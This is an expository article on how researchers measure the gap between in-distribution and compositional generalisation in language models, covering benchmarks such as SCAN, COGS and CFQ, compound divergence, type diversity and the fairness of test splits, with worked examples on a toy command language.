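# Measuring the gap between in-distribution and compositional generalisation in large language models

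## What the gap is meant to measure

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Anyone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can follow "jump twice" the first time they hear it. To find out whether a language model has this ability, researchers usually give it two tests. The first contains items like those the model learned from. The second contains the same parts in combinations that were absent from the model's training or from the examples in its prompt. The gap is the model's accuracy on the first test minus its accuracy on the second. Researchers often treat the size of the gap as a measure of systematic generalisation, which means handling new combinations reliably because one has learned the parts and the rules for combining them.

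In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) define compositional generalisation over functions rather than sentences. A model trains on some combinations of operations, such as sorting and filtering, and must then generalise to others. The idea is easiest to see in a language with few enough sentences to count.

### A language of 42 commands

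A small command language might have two verbs, "walk" and "jump", and two adverbs, "twice" and "thrice". The correct response to a command is a string of actions, so "walk" gives WALK and "jump thrice" gives JUMP JUMP JUMP. A verb can stand alone or take one adverb, which makes six phrases. The word "and" can join any two phrases, including a phrase with itself, which adds 6 × 6 = 36 commands for a total of 42. For example, "walk twice and jump" gives WALK WALK JUMP.

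The atoms of this language are its words, the smallest parts that a speaker can recombine. A compound is a combination of atoms, such as "jump twice". A split divides the commands into training and test items by a stated rule.

The most common rule is to choose the test items at random. Suppose we hold out eight of the 42 commands and train on the other 34. A program with no rule for what "twice" means can still score 100%. It splits each command at the word "and", looks up the pieces in a table of phrases compiled from the training items, and prints the stored actions. This always works because every phrase occurs in 12 of the 42 commands, so holding out any eight still leaves every phrase in the training set. A second program, which translates the verb and then repeats the result as often as the adverb requires, also scores 100%, so a random split cannot be used to distinguish the two.

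A different split can distinguish the table of phrases from the program with the rules. It holds out all 12 commands that contain "jump twice", sets aside six of the other 30 at random, and leaves 24 for training. The six form the in-distribution (ID) test, whose items come from the same draw as the training items. The 12 form the compositional test, which combines familiar atoms in ways absent from training. "Jump" appears in training in "jump thrice", and "twice" appears in "walk twice". The table of phrases still scores 100% on the ID test, but it has no entry for "jump twice", so it scores 0% on the compositional test, a gap of 100 percentage points. The program with the rules scores 100% on both tests, so its gap is zero.

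Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the conditions for such a test in set notation. Let C be the types of combination, P the basic parts and R the rules of combination. The conditions are C<sub>train</sub> ∩ C<sub>test</sub> = ∅, P<sub>test</sub> ⊆ P<sub>train</sub> and R<sub>test</sub> ⊆ R<sub>train</sub>. No type of combination appears in both training and test, but training covers every part and rule that the test needs. The inclusions matter as much as the empty intersection, because if a model has never seen "twice", its failure on "jump twice" does not show whether it can combine parts it knows.

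In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) add the condition that atoms should be about as common in the test set as in the training set, while the frequencies of compounds should differ as much as possible. They measure this difference as compound divergence, a number from 0 to 1.

### The phrase table in real data

Most datasets in this field use semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute. In GeoQuery, a collection of questions about US geography, "What states border Texas?" becomes "answer state next_to stateid texas" in one common notation. In CFQ, which Keysers and colleagues built from an online knowledge base, "Was M0 a screenwriter" becomes "select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}", where M0 stands for a name. The task suits tests of compositional generalisation because the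 sentence and the expression both have visible parts and an answer is easy to check.

In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) built a working version of the phrase-table program. Their datasets pair English questions with queries in SQL, the standard database language. The usual practice was to split by question, so the same query, with a different place or person in it, could appear in both training and test under different wordings. The program picks a query template stored from training and fills its slots with words from the question, so it cannot produce a new template. On the ordinary split of five datasets it scored between 46% and 95%, and on one of them (university students' questions about courses) it beat a neural network with a copying mechanism by 80% to 70%. When they re-split the data so that no query template appeared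 in both training and test, the program fell to 0% on every dataset and the network fell to between 0% and 32%.

On three further datasets, the template program scored at most 1% even under the ordinary split. Those datasets have only 1.1 to 1.5 questions for each distinct query, compared with 21.7 in the course-advising data. How well a system can do on a random split from memory alone therefore depends on how repetitive the dataset is, which readers can't tell from the score.

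### Where the question came from

The contrast between a phrase table and a set of rules is much older than language models. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn used it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* to argue against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might understand only one of these sentences, since each entry can be learned without the rest.

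They explained this by arguing that sentences have constituents. If "John" and "the girl" are phrases of the same type, and "loves" takes a phrase of that type on either side, then anyone who has learned the pattern can understand both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". They extended the argument to thought and concluded that mental representations must have parts too. In their view, if the mind were purely a network of associations, there would be no reason to expect that someone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other.

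Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed only that association without symbolic structure cannot guarantee systematic behaviour. They did not claim that no network could behave systematically. *Explainability Through Systematicity* likewise separates the empirical prediction that networks will struggle from the theoretical arguments about what kind of structure thought requires. A test score is evidence about the prediction but does much less to settle the theory. Using a score also changes the question somewhat, because accuracy comes in degrees, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing a connection that holds without exception in competent speakers.

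### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017) turned this argument into a benchmark in *Generalization without Systematicity*, and the experiment's design still shapes the field. They introduced SCAN, which is similar to the 42-command language but larger. Its vocabulary has 13 words, including "left", "right", "opposite", "around" and "after", and its grammar generates 20,910 commands. For example, "jump around right" means repeating "turn right, then jump" four times. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent neural networks from scratch on several splits. These networks read a command word by word and then write out the actions one at a time.

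| Split | What the test set contains | Best variant on that split | One variant across all splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" | Longer commands with "turn left", after training on that command only by itself | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Jump" | Longer commands with "jump", after training on that command only by itself | 1.2% | 0.08% |

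The phrase table shows why the near-perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks. For example, the random-split test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was new as a whole, but each half occurred 83 times in the training set. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) attributes this kind of success to fuzzy generalisation by similarity.

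The last column is more useful for comparing gaps because the network design stays the same, with fresh training for each split. Subtracting each accuracy in that column from 99.7% gives a gap of about 10 points for "turn left", 86 for length and almost 100 for "jump". The gap depends on both the model and the split, so a single figure for a model's compositional gap means little unless readers know which combinations the experimenters held out.

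The "jump" split was much harder than the "turn left" split, although both follow the same recipe. The action for turning left also appears in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the network had plenty of evidence of how it combines with other actions, whereas the action for jumping appeared only with the bare command. Lake and Baroni looked at the network's internal representations and found "run" close to "look" and "walk" (cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, where 1 means the same direction), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had apparently not learned to represent "jump" as the same sort of word. A learner with the rule for "twice" should not have needed to see "jump" in longer commands, but with eight different ones added to training, the network's accuracy on the rest reached only 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

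The network scored 90% on the "turn left" split, but its errors followed an odd pattern. In a typical run it made only 45 errors, all on commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that one never finds this sort of patchy competence in a speaker.

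Lake and Baroni concluded that their networks could not extract systematic rules from the training data. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that a follow-up study, using new splits built around phrases like "jump around right", found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks do not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks, which process a sequence in overlapping windows, did better than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no rule either.

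Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni reported a different outcome. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a network on a stream of many small compositional tasks and presented the result as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge. Willkomm and colleagues, who have since retrained that kind of network, regard the challenge as still open. Their network scored 95.2% on the benchmark, but it could answer both parts of a two-rule chain correctly and still fail on the whole chain.

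### What counts as training in a language model

Lake and Baroni trained their first networks from scratch, so they controlled all the training data. Large language models have usually been pretrained on other data before an experiment begins, so researchers have to specify which stage of learning they are testing.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text on an enormous body of writing and code. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of a particular task, adjusting its parameters so that it reproduces the target answers. In-context learning does not change the parameters. The prompt contains a few solved examples, called exemplars, and the model continues the pattern. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Fu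 and Liu's simplest reward is 1 for an answer identical to the reference and 0 for any other answer.

With fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, "new" means absent from the task's training set, while with in-context learning it means absent from the prompt. Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, therefore draw the exemplars from the same side of a split as the question for the in-distribution condition, and from the opposite side for the compositional condition. Neither definition rules out combinations seen in pretraining, and a model trained on much of the web has very probably seen "jump twice". This problem is known as pretraining leakage.

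The old splits are still hard for some models. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two models released in 2024, with seven and eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models scored 18% and 12% on SCAN's length split, and reinforcement learning raised each to about 23% at best.

### The inference

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, describe the usual inference that performance on unseen combinations reflects a model's ability to recognise and use the compositional structure of the task. They call this inference intuitively appropriate, then criticise it. Hosseini and colleagues explicitly compare this performance with the in-distribution score and ask whether the gap will eventually disappear as models grow.

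A low compositional score is ambiguous by itself, because the model may be unable to combine what it has learned, or it may never have learned the task. Comparing the score with the ID score rules out the second possibility only if the ID score is reasonably high. The simplest recurrent networks in Lake and Baroni's study scored below 1.5% even on the random split. Their gap could hardly have exceeded 1.5 points on any test, but such a small gap would not have shown that they generalised systematically.

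When the ID score is reasonably high, a small gap is taken to show that the model generalises systematically, and a large gap that it does not. The first inference holds only if a model must grasp the parts and rules to pass the compositional test. The second holds only if the novelty of the combinations is the only difference between the two tests that affects accuracy.

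## Building the in-distribution and compositional test sets

How the experimenters divide the data largely determines whether novelty is the only difference between the two tests. Every rule for dividing it makes some combinations new, but most rules also change something else, such as answer length or how often a word appears in training.

In COGS, a dataset that pairs English sentences with logical forms, researchers run both tests on a single trained model. With GeoQuery and CFQ, they usually divide the same data twice, once at random and once by a rule, and train a new model on each division. The gap is then a difference between two models that learned from different items. Keysers and colleagues limited this problem by giving every division of CFQ the same sizes, about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. Researchers designed most of these splits for small networks trained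 from scratch, but Xu and colleagues report that such tests are still widely used for large language models, through in-context learning where fine-tuning is difficult.

### Random, word and template splits

A random split gives the in-distribution test set. In GeoQuery, it might put "what states border Texas" in training and "what states border Massachusetts" in the test, so a model can succeed by reusing a stored query. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues point out that this still tests whether the model can handle new wordings, which is useful to know when the dataset covers everything users will ask.

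A word split keeps one word out of most training contexts, as the "jump" split of SCAN does. It tests a single inference, that the word behaves like others of its kind, but gives the model very few contexts from which to learn the word.

A template split tests whether a model can produce query structures that it has never had to produce before. Training might contain "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?", while the test set contains "What courses that Professor Smith teaches meet on Fridays?" To build such a split, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues replace the names and numbers in each query with variables and treat queries that then look identical as one template. They randomly assign each template, with all its questions, to either the training or the test set.

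The strictness of a template split depends on decisions that readers rarely see. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found 39 GeoQuery queries, in 17 groups, that expressed equivalent questions in different SQL. Unless these are merged, two versions of the same query can end up on opposite sides of the split. Their templates also keep table and column names, so a query for rivers that cross Florida and a query for cities in Alabama count as different templates even though they have the same structure. GeoQuery has 246 templates by this definition, but only 98 structures when table and column names are also removed. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) masks those names as well, so that queries with the same structure cannot appear on both sides of the split.

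The notation of the answers also affects the measured gap. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated their comparison on GeoQuery with logical forms instead of SQL, the template split had little effect on accuracy. The logical notation follows the wording of the question more closely, so "what state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have different logical forms but the same SQL.

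### Longer outputs

A length split puts short outputs in the training set and long ones in the test set. It tests whether the model can apply a rule more times than it had to in training. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, built one for GeoQuery with 440 training and 440 test questions. They tested two versions of T5, a language model that Google had pretrained on web text. The smaller version, T5-Base, scored 92.9% on the standard split and 39.1% on the length split.

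T5's answers were not much longer than the longest ones in its training set. A model that has learned to stop after a certain number of symbols will fail every long item, whether or not it has learned the rules. A length split therefore tests both producing long answers and combining known parts, so its gap is hard to interpret as a measure of combination alone.

### COGS: 21 types of generalisation

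Kim and Linzen (2020) instead listed the combinations they wanted to test in *COGS*, drawing on what linguists know about English and how children learn it. The types of combination fall into five groups.

| Group | Types | In training | In the generalisation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word in a new role | 9 | "A hedgehog ate the cake" | "The baby liked the hedgehog" |
| Modified phrase in a new role | 1 | "Noah ate the cake on the plate" | "The cake on the table burned" |
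| Deeper nesting | 2 | "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table" | "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor" |
| Verb in a new construction | 6 | "The crocodile blessed William" | "A muffin was blessed" |
| Noun with a new class of verb | 3 | "The cobra helped a dog" | "The cobra froze" |

The second and third groups test structural generalisation, in which the sentence structure is new. The other 18 types test lexical generalisation, in which a familiar word and a familiar structure are combined for the first time.

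Kim and Linzen generated 30,000 sentences from a probabilistic grammar and divided them at random into 24,000 for training, 3,000 for development and 3,000 for the ID test. They added 140 isolated words with their meanings and 15 exposure examples, such as the only training sentence with "hedgehog", for a total of 24,155 training items. They used separate grammars to generate 1,000 sentences for each of the 21 types of generalisation. The model has to make all 21 from the same training set.

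Small networks trained from scratch scored 96% to 99% on the ID test and 16% to 35% on the generalisation set. They scored at or near zero on all three structural types. They did better on the lexical types, and the Transformer came close to 100% on turning active sentences into passive ones. Accuracy improved significantly when Kim and Linzen raised the number of exposure examples from one to 100, but this remedy is available only for the lexical types.

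Because the types carry equal weight, the average can hide this contrast. A model that answered every lexical item correctly and every structural item wrongly would still score 18/21, or 85.7%. The problem with length also recurs in the nesting items. Training sentences nest phrases up to two deep, while the generalisation set nests them three to twelve deep. In 90.3% of their errors on nesting, the networks ended the answer too early.

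### Requests that cross domains

SMCalFlow-CS is less tidy than COGS because it comes from requests that people made to a digital assistant. *Compositional Generalization for Neural Semantic Parsing via Span-level Supervised Attention* (Yin, Fang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Some requests create calendar events and others ask about the structure of an organisation. Each request in the ID test stays within one of these domains, while requests in the compositional test combine the two, as in "create an event with my manager", where the model has to look up the manager and add them to the event.

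Given the request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", a T5 model should look up the members of the team and invite them. In a typical example of the failure the split isolates, one version instead created an event titled "Team Meeting", handling the whole request within the calendar domain.

Unlike the other splits, SMCalFlow-CS puts 8, 16 or 32 cross-domain requests into the training set. It therefore measures how far a model can generalise a kind of combination from a few examples, and a gap on this split is hard to interpret unless the experimenters report which of the three numbers they used.

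### How far a test item is from training

The splits described so far treat a combination as either old or new. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) grades novelty by counting how many attribute values a test item shares with its closest training item. Suppose the items are pictures that vary in colour, size and shape, and the test contains a large red cube. If training includes a small red cube, it shares two of its three values with the test item. If the closest training items are a small red ball, a large blue ball and a small green cube, each shares only one value with the test item.

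The second test is stricter because no red cube occurs in training, so only a model that keeps the three attributes separate can succeed. In the first test, a model that treats colour and shape as a single property could still recognise the red cube, because that pair appears in training. A test item that shares no values with any training example counts as extrapolation, and one that shares all its values with a training example counts as an ID test.

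For tasks in which a model applies a sequence of operations, Pruthi and colleagues measure two other distances between training and test. One is how much the distributions of operations over positions and neighbouring pairs differ. If "sort" always comes second in training and first in the test, the model has to apply it in a new position as well as in a new sequence. Accuracy was lower when these distributions differed more, even for models that had learned to write out the intermediate steps.

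The other measure is the share of test sequences that have the same overall effect as some training sequence. For a string whose most frequent letter is a vowel, keeping only the vowels and then finding the most frequent letter gives the same result as doing the steps in reverse order. The scores of small models trained only on final answers fell to near zero when Pruthi and colleagues kept each group of equivalent sequences entirely within either the training set or the test set. They argue that experimenters should define an unseen combination by what it does, whereas most benchmarks define it only by whether the sequence appeared in training.

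### Atom and compound divergence

Keysers and colleagues wanted a measure that would apply to any split of a rule-generated dataset and capture their two conditions, similar atoms and different compounds. For example, training might contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Both sets use the same parts equally often but combine them differently.

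To turn this into numbers, let p be the share of an atom or compound in the training set and q its share in the test set. Then

atom divergence = 1 − Σ p<sup>0.5</sup> q<sup>0.5</sup>

compound divergence = 1 − Σ p<sup>0.1</sup> q<sup>0.9</sup>

where the first sum runs over all atoms and the second over all compounds. Each sum equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common, so each divergence runs from 0 to 1. Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence at or below 0.02 and then made compound divergence as high as they could.

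Take a training set in which "walk twice" makes up 0.5 of the commands, "jump thrice" 0.4 and "jump twice" 0.1. The test set is half "jump twice" and half "walk thrice". Each command contains one verb and one adverb, so the atom shares in training are 0.25 for "walk", 0.25 for "jump", 0.30 for "twice" and 0.20 for "thrice". In the test set all four are 0.25. The sum is

0.25 + 0.25 + √(0.30 × 0.25) + √(0.20 × 0.25) ≈ 0.9975

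and the atom divergence is about 0.0025, well within the limit.

For the compounds, any command missing from one side contributes zero. Only "jump twice" occurs on both sides, and it contributes 0.1<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.5<sup>0.9</sup> ≈ 0.794 × 0.536 ≈ 0.43. The compound divergence is therefore about 0.57.

With an exponent of 0.1, a compound's training share matters very little as long as it is not zero. The next table shows results for different training shares of "jump twice", with "walk thrice" kept out of training, using exponents of 0.1 and 0.5.

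| Training share of "jump twice" | Compound divergence, exponent 0.1 | The same with exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an exponent of 0.1, cutting the share from 0.5 to 0.01 adds only 0.16 to the divergence, but removing the last 1% adds another 0.34. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they thought a compound's presence in training mattered more than whether its training and test frequencies match. If the exponent were smaller still, the divergence would approach the share of the test set made up of compounds absent from training, which is 0.5 here in every row but the last. For atoms, they used an exponent of 0.5 for both the training and test frequencies because they wanted the two to match.

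Requiring a high compound divergence is less strict than requiring that training and test share no type of combination. In the example, the divergence is 0.57 even though half of the test items are "jump twice", which also appears in training.

### The CFQ splits

CFQ has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who made them. A program generated them with 443 rules and recorded which rules went into each question. The rules are the atoms, and the compounds are the ways several rules fit together within a question. Small compounds often occur only inside larger ones, so counting both would count the same thing twice. Keysers and colleagues therefore give a compound less weight the more reliably it appears inside a particular larger compound.

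There are too many questions to try every possible split, so the algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds one question at a time to either set. Each time, it chooses the question that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to escape a dead end. Because it makes random choices, different runs give different splits, and the researchers published three with maximum compound divergence (MCD).

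The three MCD splits have compound divergences of 0.69 to 0.71, compared with 0.18 for a split by output length. A template split of the same data has a divergence of only 0.008, hardly more than a random split. Its test templates don't appear in training, but the smaller combinations within them occur about as often in the training set as in the test set.

In the original experiments, three kinds of network trained from scratch scored 97% to 99% on the random split and averaged 15% to 19% on the MCD splits. Keysers and colleagues also built splits at intermediate divergences, in steps of 0.1, and accuracy fell as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, whereas the difference in length between training and test items accounted for 11% to 22%. On SCAN, the same networks' accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about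 0.2 and then fell. Keysers and colleagues concluded that compound divergence seemed to capture the core difficulty of compositional generalisation for these networks.

Two of their own results fit this conclusion less well. The networks did worse on the output-length split than expected from its divergence, perhaps because the answers were also longer. They also scored between 29% and 37% on the first MCD split, which means they averaged at most about 14% on the other two, although the three divergences differ by less than 0.02.

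Kim and Linzen raise a different objection, that a split of this kind may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. Keysers and colleagues show 20 random questions from each side of the first MCD split and remark that the two lists are hard to tell apart. They see this as an advantage, because a model cannot be failing for an obvious reason such as length. But it also makes it hard to tell from a low score which combinations the model cannot handle. COGS does provide that information, but it does not keep the atoms about equally common on both sides. The word "hedgehog", for example, occurs in one of 24,155 training items and in all 1,000 items of one generalisation type.

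### Extending the method to human-written questions

The divergence method needs a record of the rules behind each question and answer, and no such record exists for questions that people wrote. Shaw and colleagues solved this by identifying atoms and compounds from the answers alone. In the notation they used for GeoQuery, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound. They called the result a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split, where the target is the answer the model has to produce.

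They also replaced the limit on atom divergence with the simpler rule that every atom must appear at least once in training. The algorithm splits the data at random, swaps items until the rule holds, and then keeps swapping pairs between the training and test sets as long as this raises compound divergence. The table gives their results for T5-Base on GeoQuery and on Spider, a larger collection of questions paired with SQL queries.

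| Dataset and split | Accuracy | Compound divergence | Test items with an atom absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, standard | 92.9% | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| GeoQuery, template | 87.0% | 0.07 | 0.9% |
| GeoQuery, length | 39.1% | 0.17 | 4.3% |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 54.3% | 0.19 | 0% |
| Spider, random | 82.0% | 0.03 | 6.2% |
| Spider, template | 59.2% | 0.08 | 30.3% |
| Spider, length | 49.0% | 0.08 | 27.4% |
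| Spider, TMCD | 60.9% | 0.18 | 0% |

On both datasets, the TMCD split has the highest divergence, but the length split is harder. Unseen atoms account for a small part of this mismatch on Spider, where the test sets of the template and length splits contain many atoms that are missing from the training sets. On the Spider template split, T5-Base scored 53.9% on items with an unseen atom and 61.6% on the rest.

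Requiring each atom to appear at least once in training also only weakly ensures that a model has learned it. On the GeoQuery TMCD split, 53% of T5-Base's errors were on items containing an atom that occurred in exactly one training example. Some of the gap between in-distribution and compositional performance therefore probably reflects poor knowledge of rare atoms, which the 0.02 limit on atom divergence was meant to exclude.

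### Type diversity

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) give a more direct reason to doubt that divergence measures difficulty. They suspected that the datasets were responsible for the finding that Transformers handle lexical generalisation much better than structural generalisation.

Their idea is to count the ways a grammar can build a phrase of a given type. For example, one rule builds the noun phrases "a cat" and "the mice", and another builds "a cat on a mat". The type diversity of noun phrases is the number of such rules used in the training set, and for nouns it is the number of different nouns. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase, so it gives a model plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable but very little that noun phrases are.

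To test this, they took the COGS type in which phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. They then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, still leaving out the tested combination. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it, and accuracies are averaged over 12 training runs.

| Added to the training set | Example | Accuracy |
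|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Mary saw a cat on a mat" | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases in subjects | "A dog eating a bone saw..." | 6.2% |
| Participial phrases in objects | "...saw a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | "A big dog..." | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | "...a small mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | "Big dogs..." | 69.3% |
| Verb tenses | "...a small mouse that will walk" | 73.3% |
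| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | "Big dogs a1 a bone..." | 92.4% |

The additions made the training set larger, but this does not explain the result. The first row already includes 60% more sentences of the original kinds, and accuracy without those extra sentences was 2.1%. Adding new verb tenses, which does not make the noun phrases more varied, gave a gain of four points, less than half the standard deviation between runs.

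A preliminary experiment also supports this. Moisio and colleagues added participial phrases to the training data and got 32.0% accuracy on this type with the phrases in both subjects and objects, but 0.2% with the phrases in subjects only. Wu and others had raised accuracy in 2023 by adding such phrases, and attributed the gain to surface details such as word order. If that were right, adding the phrases to subjects, where the test needs them, should have been enough. Apparently, the new phrases and the tested ones have to appear in the same position during training for the model to treat them as the same type.

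The second set of experiments used SCAN, where the researchers could control diversity more closely. They held out one item at each of three levels: the verb "jump", the pattern "opposite" (as in "jump opposite right"), and an invented word that puts three phrases into a new order. They then added between 0 and 90 made-up verbs, 0 and 90 made-up patterns, and 0 and 16 ordering words, in every combination, which gave 120 training sets of nearly equal size and a fixed test set. Accuracy rose from around 0% to 3% with little diversity of the tested type to between 60% and 90% with a lot. Results for the two structural levels (patterns and ordering words) were much like those for the lexical level (verbs).

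Adding patterns elsewhere in the grammar had mixed effects. With ten extra verbs, 90 more patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%, but with 90 extra verbs, they lowered it from 93% to 76%. The researchers suggest that in a training set of fixed size, more patterns leave fewer examples of each.

Moisio and colleagues then calculated the atom and compound divergence of these training sets. Accuracy rose with divergence at all three levels, whereas it should fall if divergence measures difficulty. The correlation between accuracy and compound divergence was 0.94 for the verb, 0.96 for the pattern and 0.89 for the ordering word. The correlations with atom divergence were 0.84, 0.97 and 0.82.

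The worked example shows how this can happen if two new commands, "run twice" and "look thrice", each make up a quarter of the training set and the shares of the old commands are halved. The training share of "jump twice" falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so compound divergence rises from 0.57 to 0.60. Atom divergence rises from 0.0025 to about 0.15, because the test set contains neither "run" nor "look". The test set is unchanged, and the training set now contains more evidence that one verb can replace another.

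Keysers and colleagues raised compound divergence by taking combinations that the test needs out of the training set, whereas Moisio and colleagues raised it by adding combinations that the test does not need but that help the model find the pattern. Because compound divergence can rise for either reason, Moisio and colleagues conclude that it is too vague to serve as a general measure of how compositional a split is, and that it explains difficulty only in some cases.

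These training sets arguably fall outside the method's intended use, because atom divergence rises along with compound divergence, and Keysers and colleagues recommended keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. This is a fair defence of the recipe for building splits but a weaker one of the claim about the core difficulty, since Keysers and colleagues also looked at splits with quite different atoms and reported that the negative correlation held there too. Whether accuracy rises or falls with divergence seems to depend on what the experimenters changed, so a split at 0.7 is not necessarily harder than one at 0.4 unless they built both in the same way from the same data.

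Type diversity is also limited as a replacement, because the count depends on which grammar the researcher uses and did not explain all the results even in this study. On SLOG, an extension of COGS with more structural types, more varied training data and a simpler answer format together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on one type rose from near zero to about 80% when the researchers diversified the noun phrases, but on another it reached only 1.8%. All the models were small Transformers trained from scratch with one group of settings per experiment, and results often varied widely between runs. Moisio and colleagues think it plausible that the difference between lexical and structural generalisation becomes insignificant for models trained on real text, which is far more varied, but they did not test this.

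## Checking that the held-out combinations are learnable and new

Moisio and colleagues raised accuracy on one COGS task from 1.7% to 92.4% without changing the test items. A low compositional score may therefore reflect training data that don't contain enough information to determine the answer. A model can then fail however well it combines what it knows, which makes the measured gap too large. Pretraining can make the gap too small, because a model that has already been trained on a supposedly new combination may pass without combining anything.

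### When a training set settles the answer

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, formally define a fair training set. They describe a task as a tree, with the inputs at the bottom and a function at each node above them that combines the results from below. Their baseline learner is a lookup table. For every function, it stores each input that occurred in training and its output, and it answers a new question by looking up each step in turn. A training set is fair if this learner gets the whole task right.

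Their example has eight formulas of propositional logic, in which one truth value implies another and the second may carry a negation sign (¬). Four of the formulas are enough for training:

| Training formula | Value of the right-hand side | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ F | F | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
| F ⇒ T | T | T |

The table contains both steps needed to evaluate T ⇒ ¬T, but not the formula itself. The third row gives ¬T = F, and the first row shows that T ⇒ F is false.

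If we replace the third row with F ⇒ F, the arrow still occurs with all four pairs of truth values, but the negation sign occurs only before F. The training data then fit negation and a function that always returns T equally well. These two functions give different answers for T ⇒ ¬T, so a wrong answer there is not evidence that the learner is unable to combine what it has learned. Every symbol still appears in training, so a split can cover all the parts and still be unfair.

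A fair split can still be hard. Geiger and colleagues built fair datasets for judging how the meanings of two sentences are related, and standard neural networks failed on them. Only networks designed for the task did well, and they still made mistakes. The definition of fairness also allows a trivial split, in which the model trains on every test item.

The definition has two drawbacks for benchmarks in this field. First, the lookup table receives the correct result of every intermediate step, and Geiger and colleagues say that any model compared with it should receive the same, but SCAN and COGS supply only the final answer. Second, taken literally, the definition rules out the "jump twice" split of the 42-command language, because the table has never stored the result of applying "twice" to JUMP. The test is useful for finding items whose answers the data do not determine, but some items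 that fail it are still reasonable to ask.

### The dispute over COGS

Moisio and colleagues read the definition more loosely, allowing a function to receive a new argument as long as the argument has the same logical form as earlier ones. "The hedgehog" has the same form as "the cake", so it is fair to test "hedgehog" as an object after training on it as a subject. "The cake on the table" has a different form from "the cake", so it is unfair to test such phrases as subjects if training showed them only as objects. All three structural types in COGS are unfair in this sense.

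Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts took a stronger position in 2025. As Moisio and colleagues report it, they hold that the difference between lexical and structural generalisation is fundamental and that the task with "the cake on the table" is not well posed. They offer three experimental results:

- A lexical task becomes harder when the tested word no longer behaves like other words of its class in training.
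- The structural task becomes easier when some of the test items go into the training set.
- Pretrained language models, which have met the structure elsewhere but not the COGS sentences, have no trouble with it.

A good argument for this position is that none of the thousands of COGS training sentences has a subject like "the cake on the table", so the rule that such phrases occur only as objects fits the data perfectly. Natural languages do have such restrictions. English uses "him" as an object but never as the subject of a simple sentence, and a learner who extended it to subjects would be wrong. In *ReCOGS* (2023), Wu and others raise the same worry, that a generalisation test may implicitly contradict its own training set.

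Moisio and colleagues reply that the three results show only that these structural tasks are harder than these lexical ones. They also find the definition of fairness unclear. Geiger and colleagues present their condition as sufficient for fairness and then call it a minimal requirement, which would make it necessary. It seems too strict to be necessary, because people easily understand a sentence whose subject is a long phrase of a kind they have never heard in that position.

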